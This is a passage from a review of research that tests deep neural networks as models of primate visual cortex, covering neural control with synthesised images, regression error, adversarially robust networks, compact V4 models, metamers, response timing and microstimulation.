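The images looked different too. The robust network's versions strengthened or weakened the contours of faces, while the standard network's mostly altered textures such as hair and fur.

A correlation does not directly measure how far a neuron's response moves. Without noise, a neuron that moved exactly a tenth as far as predicted at every step would still have a correlation of 1. Noise lowers the correlation, and lowers it more when the neuron moves less. For example, if the 11 targets cover a range of 40 spikes per second and the noise in each recorded average has a standard deviation of 3, a neuron that follows the targets fully gives a correlation of 0.97, and one that moves a tenth as far gives 0.39. The standard network's low scores could therefore mean that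 its images pushed the neurons in the right direction but only weakly, or that they often pushed them the wrong way. The slope of recorded against predicted responses would distinguish these two cases.

An experiment with ten sites in face patches and two networks gives only limited support for a general claim. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported a larger version with five macaques, sites in V3 (an area between V2 and V4), V4 and anterior IT, and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets, vision transformers and adversarially trained versions. For each site and network, the team used the layer that best predicted the site's responses. All the networks except AlexNet had similar prediction scores, but the images they produced differed a great deal. The adversarially trained ResNet and transformer consistently controlled the neurons best, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.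 Their images changed shapes more and textures less than the other networks' images did. So the advantage of adversarial training isn't specific to one architecture or to face patches.

The team announced its full evaluation in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). Wang, Prince and colleagues list three of its findings in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026). Models that predicted neurons' responses well did not necessarily control them well. Models that failed at control tended to add fine-grained patterns, which had less effect on the neurons. Some models that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which of another model's images would work.

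That last finding seems odd at first, because we would expect a model that can identify a good image when given one to be able to find one too.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

Wang and colleagues explain all three findings with a linear model, which is much simpler than a network. Suppose that an image is a list of features *x* and that the neuron's response is a weighted sum of them, *w*·*x*. A researcher uses natural images to compute *ŵ*, an estimate of the weights. The prediction score depends on how closely *ŵ*·*x* follows *w*·*x* over natural images. To make a control image, the researcher changes the features in the direction of *ŵ*. If a feature hardly varies among natural images, a wrong weight on it barely affects prediction but can make control fail.

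Take two features that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The first might be the strength of a face's outline, and the second a faint, fine-grained pattern. The neuron responds only to the outline, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression gives (1, 3). Across natural images, the correlation between predicted and true responses is

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i w_i\hat w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i w_i^2\;\sum_i\lambda_i\hat w_i^2}}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{100\times100.09}}\approx0.9996$$

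where λᵢ is the variance of feature *i*. No prediction test on real neurons could detect an error that small. Now move an image along the fitted weights. The neuron's actual change, as a share of the predicted change, is

$$\frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\hat w\cdot\hat w}=\frac{1}{1+9}=\frac1{10}$$

To raise the predicted response by 10 spikes, the search adds 1 to the first feature and 3 to the second, but the neuron fires only one extra spike. The neuron responds only to the first feature, the outline, which has changed by a tenth of a standard deviation. The second feature has changed by 30 standard deviations, so the new image is unlike any photograph.

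The example also explains the odd finding. Suppose a better model, with weights (1, 0), makes an image by changing only the outline. The poor model predicts the neuron's response to this image perfectly, because its mistaken weight applies to a feature that has not changed.

A fitted weight of 3 where the true one is 0 may look contrived, but ordinary regression makes errors of this size easily. With *n* images and noise of standard deviation σ, the typical error in weight *i* is

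$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\lambda_i}}$$

With 800 images and noise of 10 spikes, the error is 0.035 for the first weight and 3.5 for the second. Cutting the second error to 0.35 would take 80,000 images, roughly three times as many as Papale and colleagues showed their monkeys.

Ridge regression should help, since its penalty shrinks the weights that the data constrain least. In the example, a penalty of α = 80 cuts the second weight from 3 to about 0.27 and leaves the first almost unchanged, and the neuron's firing rate then changes by 93% of the predicted amount. Choosing α from held-out predictions is difficult, because here the better value reduces the prediction error by less than 0.1%, which researchers could easily miss. With thousands of features, the small errors add up and held-out prediction becomes a better guide to α, but it still depends most on the features that vary most.

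Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, to work out which weights are least reliable, given the numbers of images and features and the amount of noise. Their explanation assumes that the neuron is tuned mainly to features that vary in natural images. It also treats the response as a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas in a real network the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the picture.

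### Images on which two models disagree

A researcher can also test two models on the same image, chosen because one model predicts a strong response and the other a weak one. Such images are called controversial stimuli. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all label ordinary digits correctly, so showing which model is more like a person takes an ambiguous digit that one model labels 3 and another labels 7.

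For a neuron with two encoding models A and B, the simplest search finds an image *x* that maximises the difference in predictions, *r̂*_A(*x*) − *r̂*_B(*x*), then repeats with the models swapped. At most one model can be right about each image found this way, so every such image is informative about at least one of them. Two good models mostly agree on randomly chosen photographs, so most of the recording time is spent on images that can't separate them.

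Prince and colleagues made such images for the standard and robust ResNet-50. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that a neuron's firing rate fell for images that the standard network predicted would excite it and the robust network predicted would suppress it, and rose for images with the opposite predictions. Wang concludes that the two models share the features that matter for predicting responses to photographs, that the features specific to the robust network are closer to the brain's, and that those specific to the standard network are more often spurious.

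The robust network could have won without matching the neuron's features closely. A faint pattern is enough to change a standard network's prediction, while changing a robust network's prediction takes a visible alteration. In the two-feature example, if the outline is lowered by 5 and the faint pattern is raised by 5, the correct model predicts a drop of 5 spikes, the poor one predicts a rise of 10, and the neuron drops by 5. Because an invisible change can raise the poor model's prediction, the visible change can be the one that lowers the correct model's prediction. Any model that ignored faint patterns and roughly captured the neuron's preference for faces would win such a contest. The result is therefore good evidence that the neuron lacks the standard network's extra sensitivities, but weaker evidence that the robust network has the neuron's features right in detail.

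### What adversarial training changes

Robust networks regularly do best in these comparisons. To examine what their training changes, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, ran computer tests on models of face, body and scene regions fitted to brain scans of four people. They used 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50. Prediction scores hardly differed between the standard and robust networks. But for the standard networks, imperceptible changes to a photograph could move the predicted response from one end of its range to the other. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

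Among standard networks, a change designed for one model mostly did not work on the others. The directions in which a small change most affected each model's prediction were nearly at right angles to one another.

This limits how well standard networks can do at control, whatever the brain is like. If 14 directions are all at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with any other direction add up to at most 1. Their average squared cosine with a brain region's most effective direction is therefore at most 1/14, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.27. For small changes, the effect is proportional to the cosine, so a typical model's preferred change would have at most about a quarter of the effect of the best change of the same size. One of the 14 could match the best direction exactly, but the other 13 would then be at right angles to it and have almost no effect.

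Changes designed for robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models, and were visually interpretable. Raising the predicted response of the face region made pictures more face-like, and lowering it removed face-like features. These changes were also much larger, because it takes a larger change to produce the same predicted effect in a robust model. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared them with random noise of equal size and found that size alone did not explain the transfer. However, the robust models shared an architecture and differed mainly in how much adversarial training they had received, so their predictions could easily match one another without matching the brain's responses. The study did not scan anyone viewing the altered pictures.

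McNeal and Ratan Murty also argue that a model of visual cortex should not change its prediction when people can't see the picture change. Recordings from IT make this doubtful. Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, discusses a study by Chong Guo and colleagues, which found that IT neurons may respond to even smaller image changes than the units of adversarially trained networks do. Herzog points out that monkey vision as a whole could still be robust even if individual neurons are not. For example, the errors of many neurons might cancel when later areas combine their signals. If IT neurons are themselves sensitive to faint changes, sensitivity is a fault in a model only if the changes that affect the model differ from those that affect the neuron.

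Robust networks also make errors of their own, which appear when researchers create images they disagree on. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used BigGAN and CMA-ES to search for images that a pair of them would label differently, such as a lion for one and a race car for the other. They made 1,008 images and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images that targeted it, while the majority vote of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

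The average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and exactly one of them is right whatever a person chooses. The design does not require all four to score equally, however. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that labelled images as people do would have scored about 86%, lowering the others' scores.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are a better guide to the general level of agreement. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did no better than the rest. These results suggest that adversarial training removes one kind of error, the dependence on faint patterns, but leaves others, though they are based on labels chosen by people rather than firing rates in a monkey.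 A control experiment that compares robust networks with standard ones mostly measures the first kind of error.

### Moving one site without moving its neighbours

Prince and colleagues scored each site separately. In a face patch, any method that makes a photograph steadily more face-like might steadily increase firing at every site, so a high score doesn't show that the model has captured what distinguishes one site from another. A stricter test is to raise the firing rate at one site without changing it at neighbouring sites, which Bashivan and colleagues only partly achieved in V4.

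Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried this in IT by making almost invisible changes to photographs. They ran six experiments in three monkeys. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, shown twice each, and fitted a model of roughly ten recording sites on top of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. Overnight, they designed changes to a new set of photographs, usually 50. On the second day, they showed the original and altered versions, typically 40 times each.

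The model predicted that no single pattern, added to every photograph, would raise a chosen site. Each photograph needed its own change. If δ is the change to photograph *x*, the sites' responses shift by Δ = *r*(*x* + δ) − *r*(*x*). The researchers split this shift into a part along the intended direction *u*, a list of the desired changes scaled to length one, and a part at right angles to it:

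$$\text{intended}=\Delta\cdot u,\qquad\text{side effect}=\frac{\lVert\Delta-(\Delta\cdot u)\,u\rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of sites. One unit is the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs, so about four units cover the site's normal range. If the researchers target the first of three sites, and the sites shift by 3, 0.4 and −0.3 units, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is about 0.35.

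In one experiment, the researchers recorded from seven sites and targeted three of them in turn. The altered photographs raised activity at the targets by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 units, and activity at the other sites typically changed little. At the first target, the original photographs evoked between 54 and 294 spikes per second from several neurons combined, and the altered ones evoked an average of 514. At the second, the average for the altered photographs was 252, above the previous maximum of 223. The third target reached 152, within its normal range of 27 to 164.

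In four other experiments, the researchers tried to raise firing rates at particular combinations of sites. The average intended effect was 2.7 units, about 2.6 times the side effect. When they averaged the shifts over photographs before measuring the side effect, the ratio rose to 4.9, because the side effects differed in direction between photographs and partly cancelled. A later brain area that combined signals over several glances might reduce the side effects in the same way.

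They also used the method to write the letters "MIT" in neural activity. They split the logo into 11 columns and treated each column as a target pattern for six sites. The pictures came from 12 scenes, photographed with a phone and cropped into sequences of eight to imitate a monkey looking around. Averaged over the pictures, the recorded changes formed a recognisable logo.

The model was better at ranking the directions than at predicting how much the neurons' firing rates would change. It overestimated the intended effect in all these experiments, and it underestimated the side effects. Part of its success at ranking comes from the choice of directions. In three of the four experiments, the researchers tested, out of 637 directions, the eight that the model predicted would be easiest and the two it predicted would be hardest. Comparing extremes makes a correlation stronger than it would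 be over a random sample, and the average of 2.7 units mostly describes directions predicted to be easy. The fourth experiment sampled the whole range.

The researchers could measure side effects only at the sites they recorded, so an altered photograph that didn't affect nine recorded neighbours may still have changed the activity of many other neurons. But the experiment rules out the simplest explanation of the model's success at control, that the model had learned only one coarse feature, such as how face-like a picture is. Changing a single feature would have changed activity across the sites in the same pattern every time, so it could not have raised activity at three different targets separately.

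### A bad network or a badly fitted readout

The images are generated using a network and a readout, which is a set of fitted weights. When control fails, the network may have the wrong features, or the readout may be at fault. Gaziv and colleagues list three possible reasons for their own shortfall. Each monkey's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network can capture, the network may be a poor model of all monkeys, or the readout may be inaccurate.

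They tested the third possibility by simulation. They replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the network, so that the network was correct by construction and only the readout had to be estimated. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was one fifth of what the model predicted. In the real monkeys, the predicted ratio was below 10 and the measured ratio was 2.6, less than a fourfold drop. The comparison is rough, but errors in the readout could account for the whole shortfall, and if they do, it isn't evidence against the network.

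The same doubt applies to the standard ResNet-50 in Prince and colleagues' study, whose readout was fitted to 800 images, a small fraction of the number that Gaziv and colleagues used. Comparing it with the robust network doesn't remove the doubt, even though both models had the same images, sites and kind of regression. By Wang and colleagues' theory, the size of the error also depends on how a network's features vary over natural images. The standard network might contain every feature the neurons use, along with many low-variance ones that 800 images are too few to rule out. The robust network would then have performed better because its features are easier to fit.

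Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in the network itself. In the experiments Wang described in the 2025 talk, the team first reduced each layer to its principal components, the weighted combinations of units that vary most, and fitted the readouts with both ridge regression and lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Dropping the combinations that vary least removes the features where, according to the theory, errors should be worst, yet the robust network still controlled the neurons more precisely than the standard one. If a faint pattern in the pixels can strongly change even the main components of a standard network, no readout will fix that, because the fault arises earlier. Ren and Bashivan's V4 results also suggest a problem that better fitting would not solve, since weights fitted on synthetic pictures almost completely failed on naturalistic ones.

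Running Gaziv and colleagues' simulation on the network that failed would separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher would take units from the standard ResNet-50, add noise like a neuron's, fit a readout to 800 images, make 11 versions of each seed, and measure the correlation. If the correlation were near 0.47, a poor readout could explain the monkey result even if the network were perfect. If it were near 0.85, the readout would be good enough and the network would be at fault. Researchers could also add the second day's responses to the fitting data, make new images, and test them on a third day. Those responses are to the images that the first readout got wrong, so a network with the right features should improve quickly.

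This matters little to someone who only wants to drive neurons, because the robust network with its readout works better, but it does matter for claims about the brain. Prince and colleagues argue that controlling neurons tests how a model computes its features as well as which features it has, because the gradient that shapes each image passes through every layer. But a gradient depends only on how the output changes with the input, so two circuits that give the same output for every image have the same gradient, even if they are built differently.

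## Looking for the same computation behind the same responses

Different circuits can give the same responses, so researchers have also looked for other evidence. They have taken models apart to see how they work, searched for different images that produce the same response, followed responses over time, and stimulated neurons to see what they contribute to perception.

### Taking a model of V4 apart

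A model with millions of parameters can predict a neuron's responses without making them any easier to understand. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of macaque V4 with 60 million parameters, then compressed it to roughly 12,000 parameters with comparable accuracy. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, described the method and earlier results.

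In the preprint, the training data came from 44 sessions with three monkeys, each with a 96-electrode array in V4. A typical session recorded the responses of about 50 neurons to 2,000 images, and the sessions together used about 78,000 different images. Each image went through ResNet-50, whose weights stayed fixed, and an ensemble of small convolutional networks learned to predict the V4 responses from the activations of one of its middle layers. Chance features of the training data affect each small network differently, so averaging their predictions cancels some of the resulting errors.

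The researchers collected part of the data in a closed loop. They trained the ensemble on all the sessions so far, computed its predictions for 500,000 photographs, and showed the monkey those on which the small networks disagreed most. They used disagreement to find where the ensemble most needed data, whereas experiments with controversial stimuli use it to decide between models. The researchers also showed "gaudy" images, made by pushing every colour value in a photograph to its minimum or maximum.

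The ensemble explained 60% of the explainable variance on sessions left out of training, compared with 45% for an ordinary weighted sum of ResNet-50's units.

Cowley and colleagues first compressed the ensemble by distillation, which means training a small network to copy a large one. They ran 12 million photographs through the ensemble and trained a network with five layers of 100 filters to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. When they trained the same small network directly on the recordings instead, it explained only 11% of the variance. Distillation works better because the ensemble can supply as many examples as the researchers want, and its predictions contain no trial-to-trial noise.

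The researchers then pruned the small network separately for each neuron. They removed the filters that contributed least to its output, retrained it, and repeated this until its accuracy fell 5% below the ensemble's. The resulting compact models had a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble, and explained 55% of the explainable variance.

They also tested the compact models on the monkeys in later sessions. The photographs that the models ranked highest out of 500,000 evoked about 2.4 times the average response to random photographs, and synthetic images evoked about 2.5 times. The models had predicted larger responses to the synthetic images than to the best photographs, but the two generally evoked similar responses, so the models overestimated responses to unusual images.

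Small changes to ordinary photographs are a more delicate test. The researchers changed pixel values by an average of 4% of their range, which left the photograph looking much the same. Changes designed to excite a neuron raised its response by an average of 84%, and changes designed to suppress it lowered the response by 33%. The compact models therefore captured some of the V4 neurons' sensitivity to slight changes. This adds to the evidence from IT that a good model of a visual neuron should sometimes be sensitive to such changes.

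### Shared filters and a consolidation step

The models had so few filters that the researchers could compare them layer by layer. Nearly all the models kept many filters in the first three layers and few in the last two. Cowley and colleagues call this abrupt drop the consolidation step. Filters before this step were similar across the neurons' models, while later filters differed more. The models' final outputs were only weakly correlated, with an average squared correlation of 0.11 between pairs.

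This suggested that V4 neurons with very different preferences might use the same early features. To test this, the researchers built one model for all the neurons, with shared filters in the first three layers and separate later stages for each neuron. With only ten filters in each shared layer, the model predicted the neurons' responses better than a weighted sum of ResNet-50's units did. Accuracy began to level off at about 50 filters per layer. Shared filters with random weights did worse, so the result depends on suitable filters and not just on flexible later stages.

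On this account, a neuron that prefers dots and one that prefers curves can receive much the same information, and their preferences differ because they combine it differently. But all the compact models learned from the same ensemble, which was built on ResNet-50, so some of the similarity between their early filters may come from that common source. The researchers found that their pruning method did not explain the narrowing after the third layer. However, they chose the number of layers, so the third layer of a compact model need not correspond to any particular stage in the brain. The 2026 article also reports strong compression of models for V1 and IT.

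### How the compact dot detector works

One compact model responded most strongly to three or four small dots. Tests with artificial dots confirmed that some real V4 neurons had similar preferences. The model contained no dot-shaped filter with a positive centre and a negative surround, although that would be an obvious way to build a dot detector.

To find out how the model worked, the researchers removed filters one at a time and checked whether it still distinguished dots of different sizes. It no longer did when they removed one particular filter in the fourth layer, but no single filter in the third layer had a comparable effect. They then removed third-layer filters cumulatively, always choosing the one that mattered least. They could remove about 40 of the 54 with little effect, and only about ten contributed strongly.

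They examined six of these closely. Four respond to the curved "corners" of a dot (upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right) and excite the next stage. The other two respond to large straight edges and inhibit it. If *E*ᵢ(*p*) is the excitation from corner filter *i* at position *p*, and *I*ⱼ(*p*) is the inhibition from edge filter *j*, a simplified version of the next step is

$$o(p)=\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}E_i(p)-\sum_{j=1}^{2}I_j(p)\right)$$

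The model later adds up the results over positions.

Some made-up numbers show how this favours small dots. For a small dot, the four corner signals arrive at the same position. If each is 1 and the inhibition is 0.5, the output is 3.5. For a large dot, the corners are further apart, so their signals arrive at four different positions. The large edges also produce more inhibition, say 1 at each position, which reduces the output to zero. For a tiny dot, the signals overlap but are weak. If each is 0.2 and there is no inhibition, the output is 0.8.

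This simplified version doesn't work without the inhibition, because the four separate signals from a large dot would then add up to 4 across positions, the same total as the four overlapping signals from a small dot.

The actual model also has a fourth-layer filter with its strongest weights around the edge. This filter favours several dots spaced apart, which helps explain why the model responds more to a group of dots than to a single dot.

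All of this describes a circuit in a model. The electrodes recorded V4 neurons' responses, not the signals those neurons received, and training adjusted the model's internal filters only to match the recorded responses. A different circuit might give nearly the same responses. The real neurons might use feedback, for example, or divisive normalisation, in which the activity of surrounding neurons scales down a neuron's response. The compact models contain neither. They also leave 45% of a typical neuron's explainable variance unexplained, and some of that could depend on such a mechanism.

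Anatomists and physiologists can test the circuit's predictions. A dot-selective V4 neuron should receive excitation originating in cells tuned to curved corners and inhibition driven by cells tuned to large edges. The same V1 or V2 neuron should also contribute to V4 neurons with very different preferences. Cowley and colleagues suggest tracing the connections and perturbing the circuit. In the simplified version above, silencing the source of the inhibition would make the neuron respond to large dots as well as small ones. Silencing one group of corner cells would weaken its response to small dots.

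Researchers could run an easier check, without experiments on monkeys, by repeating the distillation and pruning from different random starting weights to see whether the same dot circuit appears each time. If different circuits predicted the neuron's responses equally well, they would have little reason to look for any particular one in the cortex.

If experiments confirmed the connections, the model and the neuron would match in their intermediate steps as well as their responses. That still wouldn't show how a dot-selective unit in an image-labelling network works. The compact models learned to imitate V4 neurons, whereas such a unit develops its preference as its network learns to label photographs. Researchers would have to analyse that unit's circuit too and compare it with the neuron's.

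### Different images with the same activations

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look exactly the same colour, because the eye has only three types of cone. Such pairs are known as metamers, and they reveal which differences the eye discards. Feather and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to artificial networks. They took a natural image *x*₀ and a layer with activations φ, and searched for another image *x* that minimised

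$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_0)\rVert^2$$

If the search succeeds, the layer has nearly the same activations for both images. Later layers receive information about the image only through this layer, so their activations are nearly the same too, and the network gives both images the same label.

Metamers can expose a difference that ordinary test images miss. For example, suppose a neuron's response is 2*a* and a unit's activation is *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two features that always have the same strength in photographs. The neuron and the unit then have the same output for every photograph. For an image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, both give 4. The unit also gives 4 for an image with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4, so the two images are metamers for the unit, but the neuron gives 0 for the second image.

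According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues tested more than a dozen visual networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could still recognise some metamers made from early layers. Those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy on them was close to chance (about 6%). The same was true of two networks that recognised spoken words. A network can therefore label an image correctly, with the same late-layer activations as for a photograph, even though a person cannot recognise anything in it.

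The differences are partly specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that the same research found other networks also failed to recognise a network's late-layer metamers. It attributes this to idiosyncrasies from both the training images and the architecture. Feather and colleagues tried several remedies, including training without labels and training on pictures with altered textures. Adversarial training helped most, making the metamers much easier to recognise, but it didn't remove the gap between networks and people.

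The result also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from a method called SnS, which looks for images that differ much more from the original while preserving a unit's response. When the images were generated from late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the SnS images far better than the metamers. So the images that have the same effect on a network include recognisable variations as well as noise-like patterns. The noise-like metamers still show that the network differs from human vision, because one clear example is enough, but they don't show everything a late layer discards.

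These experiments tested people and other networks, not macaque neurons. A person's failure to recognise a metamer doesn't show where in the ventral stream the metamer and the original image start to evoke different responses. A direct test would show a monkey both images and compare the responses in V4 or IT. If a network layer's metamers also evoked matching responses across a cortical area, that would be evidence that the area and the layer discard the same information, which a high score on natural images can't establish. The area and the layer could still discard it through different steps.

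Cobos, Muhammad and colleagues (2022) tried the neural version in mice. In *It takes neurons to understand neurons*, they fitted a deep encoding model to mouse visual cortex and searched for images whose predicted responses matched the activity that an original image had evoked. When they showed the new images to mice, the evoked activity was closer to the original than with images from other decoding methods. This tests the fitted model's predictions about what information the neurons discard. Ordinary image-labelling networks would need to pass the same test without having been trained on the neurons' responses.

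### Comparing responses moment by moment

Two circuits may produce the same final response through steps in a different order, but most comparisons count spikes in a single time window, which obscures that order. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from V1, V4 and IT simultaneously in two macaques, using 15 or 16 arrays of 64 electrodes in each animal. The monkeys viewed 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 categories. The main analyses used local field potentials, slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode, because these were less noisy than the spikes in this dataset.

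To find out when V4 might be passing information to IT, they predicted IT's activity at time *t* from earlier activity in both areas:

$$\hat y_{\text{IT}}(t)=A\,y_{\text{IT}}(t-d)+B\,y_{\text{V4}}(t-d)$$

Here *d* is the delay, and *A* and *B* are tables of fitted weights. They compared this prediction with one from IT's own past alone. Any improvement shows that V4's earlier activity contained information that IT's did not.

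V4 activity helped predict IT activity at two separate times, whereas a single feedforward pass would be expected to produce only one. V4 activity 46 milliseconds after the image appeared predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at about 120. The fitted weights were quite different for the two periods. Both IT times fall within the window from 70 to 170 milliseconds that researchers often treat as one response.

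The early and late predictions also differed in content. Anthes and colleagues took the IT activity predicted from V4, measured how similar it was for every pair of photographs, and did the same for the layers of ResNet18. The early prediction was most like the network's early layers, and the late prediction resembled its late layers more. This complicates matching areas to layers, because the best layer for IT may depend on when the activity is measured. It does not by itself rule out a feedforward explanation, because a deep network can imitate repeated processing in one area by using a separate layer for each repetition.

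The way IT activity changed over time also contained information about the photograph's category, as the following comparison shows. Chance is 1%.

| Data used to identify the category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single 10-millisecond window, linear decoder | 23.5% |
| Average from 70 to 170 milliseconds, linear decoder | 24.6% |
| The same average, recurrent network | 25.4% |
| Twenty successive time steps in shuffled order, recurrent network | 30% |
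| Twenty successive time steps in order, recurrent network | 42.5% |

The recurrent network is a decoder that reads its inputs one after another and carries information forward. Its low accuracy on the averaged data shows that the improvement didn't come just from using a more powerful decoder. Field potentials swing up and down, so averaging them could cancel useful signals, but Anthes and colleagues found the same advantage for time courses when they used spiking activity. The decoding results show that the time courses contain the information, but not that later brain areas use it. The analysis of V4 and IT is also correlational, so a third area that influences both at different delays could explain the relationship between them.

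Reproducing this sequence would be a harder test for a network than predicting the average response. The network would need to produce the right intermediate signals at the right times, which would rule out many circuits that give the same average.

The switch in face cells is an even more specific target for a model to reproduce. The cells' tuning to faces reverses while their tuning to other objects stays stable, so a general slowing or decay of the response would not produce the switch. As a check, Shi and colleagues applied their analysis to AlexNet units, which each have one fixed preferred direction. The units' tuning to faces matched their tuning to objects, as expected, so the mismatch in the cells was not just an artefact of the analysis.

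The reversal happened earlier in a middle face patch than in AM, which is further forward, so feedback from AM probably doesn't cause it. Shi and colleagues suggest that connections within the middle patch do. Doris Tsao, a senior author, told The Transmitter that initial results favour local circuits but that the team lacks "clinching evidence". If recordings or perturbations identified the circuit, researchers could check whether an artificial network that switches its tuning does so by the same mechanism.

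### Motion without objects

Researchers can use videos to test whether a network combines information over time as IT does. *Better, But Not Sufficient* reports recordings from 131 IT sites in two monkeys that watched 300-millisecond clips. Networks with simple recurrent connections predicted the responses about as well as feedforward ones, so adding these connections was not enough to reproduce the time course.

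The researchers then trained a decoder to tell which way an object was moving, using either network activations or the late responses of 83 IT neurons. They trained it on natural videos, then tested it after replacing each video's appearance with random pixels that moved as the original object had, which removed shape and texture but kept the motion. The decoder still worked well on IT responses, but it failed on activations from every kind of network, and accuracy for the video networks fell to chance.

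The networks may have had information about motion in the random-pixel clips even though the decoder failed to transfer. In natural videos, an object's appearance changes as it moves, and a decoder may learn to rely on those changes. Training a new decoder on the random-pixel clips would show whether the information was missing or in a different form. Either way, the networks differed from IT, where the same decoder worked for both kinds of video. IT might also get some of its motion signals from areas outside the ventral stream, in which case a better model of the ventral stream alone wouldn't remove the difference.

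Video networks do capture some effects of motion. Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar, in *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, measured how accurately people and networks judged the position and size of camouflaged animals in videos. People did better when the animal moved. So did several video networks, but image networks did not. Networks closer to macaque IT reproduced the human pattern better. These results are compatible with the failure on random pixels, because a camouflaged animal still has a texture and an outline that the network can follow from frame to frame.

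### Stimulating the neurons a network selects

Even a perfect record of a neuron's activity doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with that activity. Researchers can learn more by stimulating neurons and measuring how the monkey's choices change. If increasing the activity of the corresponding units changes a network's choices in the same way, the neurons and units have similar roles as well as similar responses.

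Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested this with electrodes in the IT of two macaques. A current affects all the neurons near an electrode, so they needed a network whose units also have locations. They trained versions of ResNet18 with the units of each layer arranged on a flat sheet, and added a penalty that encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike:

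$$\text{penalty}=1-\operatorname{corr}\left(r_{ij},\ \frac{1}{d_{ij}+1}\right)$$

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of units *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them on the sheet.

A few days before each experiment, the monkey viewed 4,000 images. The researchers showed the same images to the network and moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes around its deepest layer. They kept the position and orientation at which the simulated responses correlated best, on average, with those from the real electrodes. This paired each real electrode with a location in the network.

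They then simulated the stimulation. The change in activity at distance *d* from the electrode was

$$\Delta r(d)=\min\big(r_{\text{base}}+\gamma f,\ r_{\max}\big)\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

where *f* is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into firing, and λ, which grows with the current *I*, sets how far the effect spreads. They took the baseline rate as 30 spikes per second and capped the added activity at 200. They based these assumptions on earlier stimulation experiments.

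For each site, the researchers generated sequences of seven images that gradually changed in the direction the site was tuned to. On each trial, the monkey saw one image and chose which end of the sequence it matched. The researchers used the network to pick the sites and sequences for which stimulation should shift the choices most, then tested those combinations in the monkeys, mixing trials with and without stimulation.

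The predicted and observed shifts had a correlation of 0.53 across both animals, although the network tended to overestimate the effect. In a second experiment, stimulation significantly shifted one monkey's choices in the intended direction (*p* = 0.043). The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment in the other monkey because the signal from its electrodes had deteriorated.

These results support more than a match in responses, because the network predicted something about how activity affects behaviour. But the prediction also depended on the electrode mapping, the formula for the current and a rule for turning activations into choices. The image sequences came from the monkey's own recorded tuning, so one could predict the direction of the shift without a network, by assuming that stimulating a site makes the monkey choose the end of the sequence that the site prefers. Sites with stronger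 and more reliable tuning might also produce larger shifts. To credit the network's later processing, researchers would need to show that it predicts the size of the shifts better than the sites' tuning does.

### What stimulation does to the picture a monkey sees

The effect of stimulating IT depends on what the monkey is looking at. Azadi, Bohn and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral detection of optogenetic stimulation in inferior temporal cortex*, made neurons in IT sensitive to light and trained macaques to report when light activated them. The monkeys found the stimulation hardest to detect when they were looking at a blank screen. So the stimulation can't simply add a fixed image to whatever the monkey sees.

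Azadi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral detectability of electrical stimulation of inferior temporal neurons*, then electrically stimulated neurons in one monkey and compared its detection of the stimulation with the neurons' responses to images. The more strongly the images drove the neurons, the more easily the monkey detected the stimulation (a correlation of 0.81), although a strong response might have been expected to leave less room for the current to add anything. The result needs repeating in other animals, but it connects a neuron's preferred images with the perceptual effect of activating it.

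Evolved images would allow a sharper test of that connection. If it holds beyond ordinary pictures, stimulation at a site should be easier to detect while the monkey views the image evolved for that site than while it views one evolved for another. Researchers could test a network in the same way by adding activity to a matched unit while the network processes the same images, then checking whether the change in output depends on the image as it does in the monkey.

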